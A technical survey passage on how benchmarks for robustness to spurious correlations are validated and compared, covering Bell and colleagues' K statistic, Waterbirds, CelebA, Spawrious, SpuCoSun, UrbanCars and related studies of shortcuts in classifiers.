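With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.38. Researchers can rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation, but *Measured or Real?* found that this can give impossible values when the estimated reliabilities are close to zero or negative.

The two benchmarks may also test different things. Yang and colleagues class NICO++ as a dataset with rare attributes, rare classes and combinations of class and context that are missing from the training set, but not as one with a spurious correlation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why results might differ. In its account, Waterbirds and CelebA have simple spurious signals that shift strongly, which favours methods that use group labels or match statistics of the features, but more complex and subtle shifts may not favour these methods. This explanation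 fits group DRO's results better than those of MMD, which matches feature distributions but did worst of all on CelebA.

### Requirements for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues argue against averaging over benchmarks that contradict one another, because some may not measure the intended property. They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark: ERM failure, discriminative power and convergent validity. They tested these requirements on nine existing benchmarks and two they built. They followed Yang and colleagues' search procedure and chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

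The ERM failure criterion requires ordinary training (empirical risk minimization, or ERM) to do clearly worse on some groups than on others, because otherwise a mitigation method has nothing to fix. The measure is the standard deviation of the ordinary model's accuracy across groups, which would be 12.5 points for Liu and colleagues' Waterbirds network.

A benchmark has discriminative power if different methods get different scores on it. It is measured by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. A low value could also mean that all the methods are equally weak, but Bell and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter in practice. In their results, benchmarks with larger gaps between groups under ordinary training also separated the methods more, so these two requirements overlap considerably.

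Convergent validity concerns agreement between similar benchmarks, so Bell and colleagues also needed a measure of similarity.

### How K measures similarity

Bell and colleagues compare benchmarks by how much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. They argue that this depends on how often the label and the spurious feature occur together, how easily a model can learn the spurious feature, and how easily it can learn the core feature.

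Mutual information, the usual measure of a spurious correlation, captures only how often the class label and the spurious attribute occur together. It would stay the same if someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise but kept the background labels, although a model could no longer use the backgrounds. It would also stay the same if someone blurred the birds instead, although a model would probably rely on the backgrounds more.

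Their alternative, K, compares two models. One comes from ordinary training. The other is the same network trained with a reweighted loss, in which an example with label $y_i$ and spurious feature $a_i$ has the weight

$$
w_i = \frac{N}{N_{a_i,y_i}},
$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and $N_{a_i,y_i}$ the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land a weight of about 1.4. The reweighted model therefore pays a high price for errors on the rare groups.

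K is the logarithm of a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that two models assign to the same data. The data here are the correct labels of the worst test group:

$$
K = \log \frac{P\big(Y^{\text{worst}} \mid X^{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{reweighted}}\big)}{P\big(Y^{\text{worst}} \mid X^{\text{worst}}, M_{\text{ordinary}}\big)}.
$$

If the images are independent, each probability is a product over the images, so the logarithm is a sum:

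$$
K = \sum_{i \in \text{worst group}} \log \frac{p_{\text{reweighted}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{p_{\text{ordinary}}(y_i \mid x_i)}.
$$

As an invented example, the table gives the probability that each model assigns to the correct label for three waterbirds on land.

| Image | Ordinary model | Reweighted model | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 |

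The sum is 1.78 and the average is 0.59. With six such images instead of three, the sum would double and the average would stay the same.

Bell and colleagues write K as a joint probability, which implies a sum over images, but they do not say whether they divide it by the number of images. Their values make sense only as averages. If the Waterbirds value of 1.32 were a sum over 642 images, it would mean that reweighting typically raised the probability of the correct label by 0.2%, which does not fit its large effect on worst-group accuracy. As an average, it means reweighting typically made that probability 3.7 times as high. For CelebA, where K is 2.39, the probability was typically about 11 times as high.

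K also depends on how confident the ordinary model is in its mistakes. Suppose it had given image 1 a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2. It would still get one image right, and the reweighted model would still get all three right, but the average would rise from 0.59 to 2.36. Two benchmarks with the same gap in accuracy can therefore have very different values of K.

### The checks on K

Bell and colleagues tested K on altered versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. K increased in both datasets as they strengthened the correlation between the label and the spurious feature. In Waterbirds, it decreased when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey, and increased when they added noise to the birds. Background noise did not reduce K when the background and the bird were already uncorrelated, which is also expected. K became less informative when they assigned wrong background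 labels to some images, so it depends on accurate group labels.

They also built two new datasets. Citybirds is a copy of Waterbirds with backgrounds that are either urban (streets and downtown areas) or rural (farms and fields). It has the same group sizes as Waterbirds and the same K of 1.32. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with the continent as the supposed spurious feature. A simple classifier trained on a pretrained network's features could not identify the continent better than chance, so a model should have little opportunity to use it.

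Animals vs. Plants is the most informative of these checks, because its group sizes also match those of Waterbirds exactly. The two datasets therefore have the same mutual information, but K is 0.22 for Animals vs. Plants and 1.32 for Waterbirds.

The measure was fairly stable when Bell and colleagues changed how they computed it. Replacing the reweighted model with one trained by group DRO gave values that correlated at 0.97 with the originals. Other learning rates and batch sizes gave correlations above 0.9. Even with correlations this high, individual values can move by several hundredths, which is sometimes enough to change which benchmark is closest to a given dataset.

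### K and class imbalance

Reweighting the groups also corrects for rare classes, so K can be high where the spurious correlation is weak. The table below lists K alongside two of Yang and colleagues' measures. Normalized mutual information measures how strongly the label and the spurious feature are linked. The class gap is the difference in share between the most and least common classes. The figures for Animals vs. Plants follow from its group sizes.

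| Benchmark | Normalized mutual information | Class gap | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.11 | 0.70 | 2.39 |
| CheXpert | below 0.001 | 0.80 | 1.35 |
| Waterbirds | 0.67 | 0.54 | 1.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| MetaShift | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| MultiNLI | 0.04 | 0.001 | −0.15 |
| NICO++ | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.47 |

CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays labeled "finding" or "no finding", and its groups combine these labels with race and gender. Race and gender are almost unrelated to the label, but nine tenths of the images are in one class, and K is slightly higher than for Waterbirds. In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious feature is whether the photograph was taken indoors or outdoors. Its correlation is slightly stronger than CelebA's, but its classes are nearly balanced and its K is close to zero.

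Class imbalance does not fully determine K. Animals vs. Plants is as imbalanced as Waterbirds but has a low K, and changing the backgrounds in Waterbirds changed K while the class sizes stayed the same. K therefore follows the spurious correlation well within one dataset, but differences in K across datasets also reflect the effect of rare classes. CelebA's high K is consistent with the finding that class balancing alone can provide much of the gain on that dataset.

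### Results for the benchmarks

Bell and colleagues then tested whether each benchmark agrees more with others that have a similar K. For benchmark $i$, they fitted a straight line to its agreement with each other benchmark $j$:

$$
r_{ij} \approx \alpha_i - \beta_i\,|K_i - K_j|.
$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ measures convergent validity. For Waterbirds, it is 0.41, so agreement falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

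| Benchmark | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
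| MultiNLI | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds and CelebA meet all three requirements and score among the highest on convergent validity. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet all but convergent validity. ImageNetBG, which tests whether ImageNet classifiers rely on backgrounds, meets none. Bell and colleagues do not give a numerical threshold. ImageNetBG fails on discriminative power and MetaShift passes, though their spreads across methods differ by less than a point.

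ImageNetBG fails because the version in Yang and colleagues' collection has no background labels. Its "groups" are its nine classes, which are all the same size, so reweighting gives every image the same weight and is identical to ordinary training. In Yang and colleagues' results, the two have the same scores on every metric. K is therefore close to zero however much a network relies on the background. This version is unsuitable for comparing methods that need groups, but the result does not show that backgrounds have little influence on ImageNet classifiers.

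The verdict on MultiNLI is also less certain than it appears. Bell and colleagues used BERT for the text datasets and ResNet-50 for the images, and they note in a footnote that K is not comparable between the two models. CivilComments is the only other text benchmark in the study, so MultiNLI's slope must come mainly from comparisons with image benchmarks. The same objection applies to CivilComments' score of 0.30.

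Independent reasons support treating the two text benchmarks separately. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) describes CivilComments as a dataset with imbalanced classes and MultiNLI as one with imbalanced attributes, and applies the term "spurious correlation" only to its other three datasets. Bell and colleagues add that their result is not a criticism of MultiNLI, which its creators designed for a different purpose.

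### How much weight the slopes can bear

Each slope is based on at most ten other benchmarks, and the agreement between any two benchmarks contributes to the slopes of both. A single unusual benchmark can therefore affect many of the results.

Citybirds influences the result for Waterbirds particularly strongly because it adds a point to the fitted line with no difference in K and probably high agreement, which makes the slope steeper. The two benchmarks predictably rank methods similarly, since the same script produced both, with the same sorting of species and the same group sizes. Citybirds presumably also labels the same meadowlarks and towhees as waterbirds. Their agreement shows that the choice of scenery matters little, but it is weak evidence that either benchmark measures robustness to spurious correlations.

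Yang and colleagues' published scores do not include Citybirds, so they show what happens without it:

| Benchmark compared with Waterbirds | Difference in K | Agreement (r) |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| CelebA | 1.07 | 0.38 |
| MetaShift | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| MultiNLI | 1.47 | 0.38 |
| NICO++ | 1.79 | −0.15 |

Agreement with the first four benchmarks is almost constant. A line through all five points has a slope of 0.33, which falls to 0.07 without NICO++. This check is only partial, because it omits CheXpert and Coloured MNIST, uses Yang and colleagues' scores instead of Bell and colleagues' reruns, and mixes text and image models. But it suggests that the high convergent validity of Waterbirds may depend largely on a near-copy and one noisy benchmark.

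The slope also doesn't measure how strongly benchmarks agree. A benchmark whose correlations with others fell from 0.2 to −0.2 could have the same slope as one whose correlations fell from 0.9 to 0.5. This matters for CelebA because no other benchmark has a similar K, and the closest, CheXpert, is 1.04 away. So CelebA's score shows that it agrees less with very different benchmarks than with moderately different ones.

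Another difficulty is that K's definition includes a mitigation method. A high K means that reweighting greatly improves the ordinary model's predictions for the worst group. The benchmarks also rank ordinary training and reweighting, so two benchmarks with a high K will both tend to place reweighting well above ordinary training, which raises the correlation between them. Using group DRO to compute K does not remove the problem, because the benchmarks rank it too.

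Benchmarks can agree because they share a fault, as Jacobs and Wallach warned. Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert all have one class much larger than the other. A method that handles rare classes well could score well on all three without being good at ignoring spurious features.

Bell and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They distinguish meeting a requirement from passing their test of it, and note that outliers can inflate a standard deviation. They recommend considering several kinds of evidence together. Their tests also require group labels, so they cannot be used when nobody has identified the spurious feature.

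### Choosing a method by the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners compute K for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that did best on that benchmark. They compared this strategy with two others. One was to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. The other was to use the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, which was resampling (drawing examples from small groups more often).

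In a leave-one-out test, each dataset in turn stood in for a practitioner's new problem, and the method was chosen using results on the other datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Best over all benchmarks | Best over valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 | Citybirds |
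| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 | Waterbirds |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 | Coloured MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 | MetaShift |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 | NICO++ |

Choosing a method by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. But most of the differences are small, and on MetaShift the chosen method was 7.7 points worse than resampling. On average, this rule was 0.3 points better than group DRO and 0.5 points worse than using resampling everywhere. It beat group DRO on six of the eight datasets, but a result at least that good would happen about one time in seven if each comparison were a coin toss.

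Even the closest benchmark is often not very close, differing in K by more than 0.5 for CelebA, Coloured MNIST, MetaShift and NICO++. The rule can also select a worse method when two benchmarks are nearly identical. LISA was the best method on Waterbirds, but on Citybirds, a near-copy, it scored 88.52% while reweighting scored 90.50%. LISA led reweighting on Waterbirds by only 0.3 points, or about two images in a group of 642, so chance could easily have decided which method the rule selected.

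The gains on NICO++ may be equally fragile. Bell and colleagues report scores of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% for different methods. These scores are about 2.22 percentage points, or 1/45, apart. If the worst group had 15 images, one more correct image in one of three runs would raise the average by that amount.

#### Dollar Street

Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world, was the most realistic test. Earlier research had found that image classifiers do significantly worse on its photographs from outside the West. Bell and colleagues trained models to recognize 42 kinds of object and used geographic regions as the groups. They kept only kinds that appear in every region.

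The benchmark closest to Dollar Street was NICO++, on which focal loss had done best. On Dollar Street, focal loss had a worst-group accuracy 0.6 points higher than group DRO. The gain is in the predicted direction, but it is small, and the ranking of methods on NICO++ is unreliable.

Dollar Street's low K is more informative, because it suggests that spurious correlations are not the main reason for the gap between regions. Bell and colleagues ask whether methods for spurious correlations are a useful way to reduce the Western bias of image classifiers. A practitioner could use K to decide whether such methods are worth trying. But a low K shows only that reweighting did not help, and a model might still rely on a spurious feature that the group labels do not record.

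#### The cost of computing K

Computing K requires group labels and two trained models. A practitioner with those labels could instead compare a few methods directly on validation data, as researchers normally do when choosing settings. K could still save time if there are many methods, since a full search means training each one many times.

Bell and colleagues also looked for methods that do well on most benchmarks. Resampling, reweighting, group DRO and classifier retraining (refitting the final layer on class-balanced data) typically scored high, with little variation. Starting with one of these is simpler for a practitioner than matching K, and the leave-one-out results give little reason to expect it to do worse.

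### A comparison with 56 other AI benchmarks

Researchers have begun to apply the same ideas to language models. *BenchBrowser* (2026) compares how eight models rank on different sets of test questions for the same use. It takes into account that small question sets limit how closely two rankings can agree. A similar adjustment would help with noisy benchmarks such as NICO++.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, with 53 language models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks were supposed to measure capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 aspects of safety, such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure, then excluded eight because the best models scored too similarly or the results depended on formatting.

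Unlike Bell and colleagues, they ranked finished models instead of training methods, and they judged how similar benchmarks were by their stated purpose instead of a statistic such as K. They also tested discriminant validity systematically, by checking whether benchmarks for the same concept agree more than benchmarks for different concepts. They used rank correlations, which are less sensitive to extreme scores than Pearson's r.

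Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly. Capability benchmarks agreed well, but reasoning benchmarks often agreed as much with knowledge benchmarks as with one another, so high agreement did not show that a benchmark measured reasoning in particular. Desai and colleagues note that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on all these tests.

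They also found that a shared test format can produce agreement. In a regression that included both factors, sharing a score format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Tests of gender and racial bias from the same benchmark agreed with each other more than tests of gender bias from different benchmarks did. The problem is worse for Waterbirds and Citybirds, which share the same birds, construction and metric.

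A benchmark can measure something other than its stated concept. For example, the bias benchmark BBQ includes questions about social situations that the text does not give enough information to answer. A biased model may answer them with a stereotype, but a model that reasons poorly can make the same mistake. Model rankings on BBQ's accuracy score agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

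Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is faulty. A concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate, and authors often describe only vaguely what they intend to measure. Robustness to spurious correlations could also have several parts, since ignoring an irrelevant background and using a negation word correctly require different abilities.

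Yang and colleagues' scores allow a small test of discriminant validity for Waterbirds and CelebA by comparing them with MIMICNotes, a dataset for predicting from clinical notes whether a hospital patient will die. Deaths are rare in MIMICNotes, but gender, which defines the groups, is almost unrelated to the outcome, so the dataset tests how methods handle a rare class with practically no spurious correlation. If CelebA mainly measures robustness to spurious correlations, its scores should agree more with those on Waterbirds than with those on MIMICNotes.

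| Benchmarks | All 19 methods | Without MMD | Without last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA and Waterbirds | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| CelebA and MIMICNotes | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds and MIMICNotes | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

Across all 19 methods, CelebA scores agree more closely with MIMICNotes scores than with Waterbirds scores, as would be expected if CelebA scores depended mainly on how methods handle rare classes. Without MMD, they agree more closely with Waterbirds scores. Waterbirds scores agree more closely with CelebA scores than with MIMICNotes scores, but not when last-layer retraining is left out. Because leaving out a single method can change the results, 19 methods are too few to settle which benchmarks agree most closely.

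## What happens when one property of a benchmark is changed at a time

Methods rank differently on Waterbirds and NICO++, but comparing the two benchmarks can't show why, because they differ in their images, number of classes, group sizes and much else. Several teams have built variants intended to change one property and keep the rest as similar as possible. Most of these variants also change other properties, which limits what each comparison can prove.

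### Which classes appear with which backgrounds

Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023), in *Spawrious*, argue that Waterbirds and CelebA have become too easy. They cite a worst-group accuracy of 90.5% for group DRO, and Idrissi and colleagues' finding that simple class balancing removes most of the difficulty. Their own test has equal numbers of images of four dog breeds, in six settings such as snow and jungle. The image generator Stable Diffusion produced the 152,064 pictures, and a captioning model filtered out those without a visible dog.

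In the one-to-one versions, each breed has a typical background, which accounts for 97% of its images in one part of the training set and 87% in another. The remaining images of all four breeds share a single background. In the test, each breed appears only on a background it never had in training, usually one that was typical of another breed. In the many-to-many versions, two breeds share one pair of backgrounds in training and the other two share another pair. The two groups of breeds swap backgrounds in the test.

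The table gives average test accuracy, in per cent, for a ResNet-50.

| Version | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Best of six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, easy | 77.5 | 80.6 | 89.7 |
| One-to-one, medium | 76.6 | 76.0 | 81.1 |
| One-to-one, hard | 71.3 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Many-to-many, easy | 83.8 | 80.0 | 85.8 |
| Many-to-many, medium | 53.1 | 61.0 | 67.8 |
| Many-to-many, hard | 58.7 | 60.9 | 68.9 |

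Among the hard versions, accuracy was below 70% only on the many-to-many one, although Lynch and colleagues describe the hard versions in general that way. The many-to-many design is not always harder, since ordinary training scored highest on the easy many-to-many version.

The three many-to-many versions group the same breeds together and have the same number of images, but their scenery differs. For example, bulldogs and dachshunds appear on dirt and in the jungle in the easy version, and in deserts and mountains in the medium one. Ordinary training's accuracy was about 31 points lower on the medium version than on the easy one. Lynch and colleagues set the difficulty levels according to how well ordinary training did, and they offer no theoretical explanation for the differences. The Citybirds results suggested that scenery has little effect on how methods rank, but these results show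 that it can greatly affect their accuracy. How badly a network fails on Waterbirds therefore depends partly on the designers' choice of oceans, lakes and forests.

Apart from any effect of the scenery, Spawrious scores are lower partly because the methods had less information. The training data contain none of the combinations of breed and background in the test set, so group DRO has no rare examples to emphasize, whereas Waterbirds has 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Lynch and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on data that resemble the training set, while most Waterbirds results rely on a balanced validation set with group labels.

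### How quickly a network learns the shortcut

*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) calls the older tests "very simplistic" because they have few classes and groups, and a spurious feature that networks learn very early in training. Just Train Twice and similar methods depend on the spurious feature being learned early, because they use an initial network's mistakes to guess which examples belong to the rare groups. If that network has already begun to use the core feature, its mistakes identify those examples less reliably.

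To test this, they built two versions of a dataset called SpuCoSun. The task is to classify scenes into four kinds, and the spurious feature is an object added by an image generator. In the fast version, each kind of object has one form, so the object typical of recreational scenes, for instance, is always a golf ball. In the slow version, it can be a basketball, a golf ball or a tennis ball, so the network takes longer to learn the category. The images are otherwise identical. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent. SPARE and environment inference also guess the groups.

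| Method | Guesses the groups | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 21.9 | 29.3 |
| Just Train Twice | Yes | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| SPARE | Yes | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| Environment inference | Yes | 64.4 | 65.9 |
| Upweighting groups | No | 64.4 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | No | 64.7 | 65.5 |

The shortcut that models learn more slowly did less harm to ordinary training but more harm to two of the three methods that infer the groups. From the fast version to the slow one, Just Train Twice lost 7.7 points while upweighting the known groups gained 5.5, so the gap between them grew from about one point to 14. A test with only an easily learned shortcut can therefore make a method that infers the groups look about as good as one that is given them.

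### More groups and more classes

Joshi, Xue and colleagues also compared Waterbirds and CelebA, which have four groups each, with three datasets that have more. UrbanCars has eight groups and two classes. SpuCoAnimals has eight groups and four classes (landbirds, waterbirds, small dogs and big dogs), with photographs from ImageNet. SpuCoSun has 16 groups and four classes. Averaged over the methods, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 points with eight groups and 18 points with 16 groups.

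Joshi, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can vary the number of groups or classes without changing other properties of the data. Their comparison also changed the starting network, from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for the three existing datasets to one trained by CLIP for their own two, so that they would not test on images the network had already seen.

Part of the widening gap is sampling error, which makes having many groups look harder than it is. UrbanCars has eight groups with 125 test images each. If a classifier were truly 84% accurate on every group, its lowest measured group accuracy would still be about 4.7 points too low on average. With 16 groups of 250 images and a true accuracy of 70%, the error would be about 5 points, compared with less than 1 point on Waterbirds. These are upper limits because real groups differ in accuracy.

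SpuCoAnimals scores also vary widely between studies. *Invariant Learning via Probability of Sufficient and Necessary Causes* (2023) reports worst-group accuracies of 8.3% for ordinary training and 36.7% for group DRO. Joshi, Xue and colleagues later reported 39.0% and 67.1%. The 30-point difference between the studies is as large as the gap between the two methods, and probably comes from the starting network, the training settings or changes to the dataset.

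Alavi compares the datasets' difficulty more fairly, using the same ResNet-50 and nearly the same training procedure on each. The Spawrious columns are for the hard versions, and all figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Spawrious, one-to-one | Spawrious, many-to-many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1 | 44.8 | 20.0 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| Just Train Twice | 80.6 | 49.8 | 71.2 | 53.7 | 26.6 |
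| Group DRO | 86.3 | 87.6 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |

Group DRO and last-layer retraining score lower on all three newer tests than on Waterbirds or CelebA. Just Train Twice also scores lower on them than on Waterbirds, but it scores higher on UrbanCars and the one-to-one version of Spawrious than on CelebA. The ranking of the methods also changes. Last-layer retraining beats group DRO by 5.9 points on Waterbirds but trails it by 8.2 on the one-to-one version of Spawrious. Just Train Twice beats ordinary training on Waterbirds but does worse than ordinary training on both versions of Spawrious.

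### Adding a second shortcut

Waterbirds records one spurious feature, but a photograph can contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study two at once. Each image shows a car in the centre, an urban or rural background, and an object on the right, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only the background fails to match in 4.75%, only the object fails to match in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%, or about 20 of the 8,000 images. The test set is balanced.

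They then gave mitigation methods labels for one or both features. The accuracies below follow from the gaps they report, and each is an average over the two kinds of car.

| Method | Only background misleading | Only object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
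| Group DRO, both labels | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

When group DRO was given only background labels, it made the network rely less on the background but more on the object. Accuracy fell by 17 points on images where only the object was misleading and rose by 10 points on images where both features were. The images with both misleading features remained the hardest, so worst-group accuracy alone would have shown an improvement. Li and colleagues therefore report a separate gap for each feature and for the two together.

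Methods that infer the groups can also correct one shortcut while strengthening the other. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After a second pass, both figures were about 71%. Just Train Twice narrowed the background gap and widened the object gap when its first network trained for one pass, and did the reverse when that network trained for two.

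UrbanCars has a second shortcut that Waterbirds lacks, but the two benchmarks also differ in class balance. The appendix to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* notes that UrbanCars has balanced classes, while more than three quarters of Waterbirds images belong to one class. Comparisons within UrbanCars are therefore better evidence about multiple shortcuts than comparisons between UrbanCars and Waterbirds scores.

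#### Why removing one shortcut can cause errors

Alavi explains the effect with a simple model in which each feature either agrees with the correct label or points to the other class. Let $r$ be a feature's reliability, the share of training examples in which it agrees with the label. If the classes are balanced and the features are independent once the label is known, logistic regression with unlimited data gives each feature the weight

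$$
s = \log\frac{r}{1-r}.
$$

For an example whose core feature is correct, the margin is

$$
M = s_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing shortcuts}} s_j - \sum_{\text{reversed shortcuts}} s_j ,
$$

where the sums include only shortcuts the model still uses. The answer is right exactly when $M$ is positive.

Suppose the core feature has a reliability of 0.95, shortcut A 0.97 and shortcut B 0.90. Their weights are then 2.94, 3.48 and 2.20. The table gives the margin for each kind of example, computed from the unrounded weights.

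| Example | Both shortcuts in use | B removed | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reversed | 8.62 | 6.42 | 5.14 |
| Only A reversed | 1.67 | −0.53 | 5.14 |
| Only B reversed | 4.22 | 6.42 | 0.75 |
| Both reversed | −2.73 | −0.53 | 0.75 |

When only A is reversed, the core feature and B together outweigh A, so the model's answer is right. Without B, the core feature cannot outweigh A, so a second group goes from right to wrong. Removing B also raises the lowest margin in the table from −2.73 to −0.53, but that margin is still negative, so worst-group accuracy stays at zero in this model.

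In general, removing a shortcut causes errors in a group exactly when the shortcut agrees with the label in that group and the group's margin was positive but no larger than the shortcut's weight. The lowest margin across groups can only rise, because it equals the core feature's weight minus the weights of all remaining shortcuts. Removing A first would have been better here. The core feature outweighs B, so the model would classify every group correctly even though it still used B.

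#### Tests of the rule on images

Alavi tested the rule on a new version of Waterbirds with two shortcuts. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images, and a semi-transparent watermark matches it in 90%. To remove a shortcut, Alavi randomized it in every training image, for example by replacing the background with a random land or water scene. The results are averages over five runs.

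| Shortcut removed | Group that lost accuracy | Its accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Only the watermark misleading | 97.3 → 93.5 | 66.5 → 93.4 |
| Watermark | Only the background misleading | 91.9 → 86.2 | 66.5 → 85.8 |
| Both | – | – | 66.5 → 98.2 |

The losses are much smaller than the gains in worst-group accuracy, so removing one shortcut was still worthwhile by that standard. But if the two features are independent, images with only a misleading watermark make up 9.5% of data like the training set, and images on which both features mislead make up 0.5%. Users might therefore notice the small loss more often than the large gain.

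In a second experiment, Alavi added four shortcuts, including a coloured tint and a border, to small photographs of cats and dogs. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. Alavi then retrained the network with every combination of shortcuts removed. Of the statistically significant changes in group accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. The rule predicts a loss of support when the removed shortcut had been helping against one still in use, and in those cases accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average.

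The rule also wrongly implies that once the model no longer uses any shortcut that misleads it on a group, removing other shortcuts should not affect that group. Such groups lost 8.5 points when Alavi removed further shortcuts. The animal is hard to recognize in these small pictures, and the remaining shortcuts had been correcting the model's mistakes about it.

Real networks may also shift their reliance among shortcuts in ways the simple model does not describe. *MiMu* (2025) trained networks on natural photographs with a background shortcut, a watermark shortcut or both. The network trained with both did better than the one trained with only the background shortcut, but worse than the one trained with only the watermark. It apparently relied less on the background when it could also use the watermark, so adding a shortcut does not always make a network less robust.

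The standard Waterbirds test cannot detect when a method trades one shortcut for another, because its groups record only the background. A method might reduce reliance on the background while increasing reliance on another feature, such as image sharpness or the way the bird was cut out. If that feature still agreed with the label in the test images, the score would go up. A high score on Waterbirds or CelebA is therefore evidence only about reliance on the recorded feature, not about reliance on shortcuts in general.

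The four-shortcut experiment also suggests that ordinary training doesn't always learn good features. Retraining only the last layer on edited images gave a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on the two-shortcut Waterbirds, where the network had been pretrained on ImageNet. On the cats and dogs, where the network was trained from scratch, it gave 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave about 71%. The network trained from scratch had apparently never learned to recognize the animals, so a new last layer had few useful features to draw on.

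### Reversed backgrounds and unfamiliar ones

A background can mislead a classifier because it appeared with another class in training or because it is new. *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tests these two causes separately. Its images are handwritten digits, shown as black silhouettes on small photographs. In training, each of the ten digits has its own set of $N$ photographs, so the background alone identifies the digit. One test reshuffles these backgrounds among the digits, and the other uses photographs the network has never seen.

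The thesis compares single networks with ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks. With four backgrounds per digit, the accuracies were:

| Test | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar backgrounds, reshuffled | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| New backgrounds | 45.7% | 67.6% |

Reshuffling familiar backgrounds did more harm than introducing new ones, by 25.5 points for the ensemble (95% interval 22.6 to 29.0). Using an ensemble added 4.6 points on reshuffled backgrounds and 21.9 on new ones, so a researcher who ran only the reshuffled test might dismiss a method that helps considerably with new backgrounds. With eight backgrounds per digit, however, the ensemble also gained 17.1 points on the reshuffled test, so its value depends on how easily a network can learn the shortcut.

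Waterbirds resembles the reshuffled test because its mismatched images use the same kinds of scenery as the training set. A method could learn to ignore forests and lakes and still fail on unfamiliar scenes, so its Waterbirds score is weak evidence of how well it would classify birds in deserts or on city streets.

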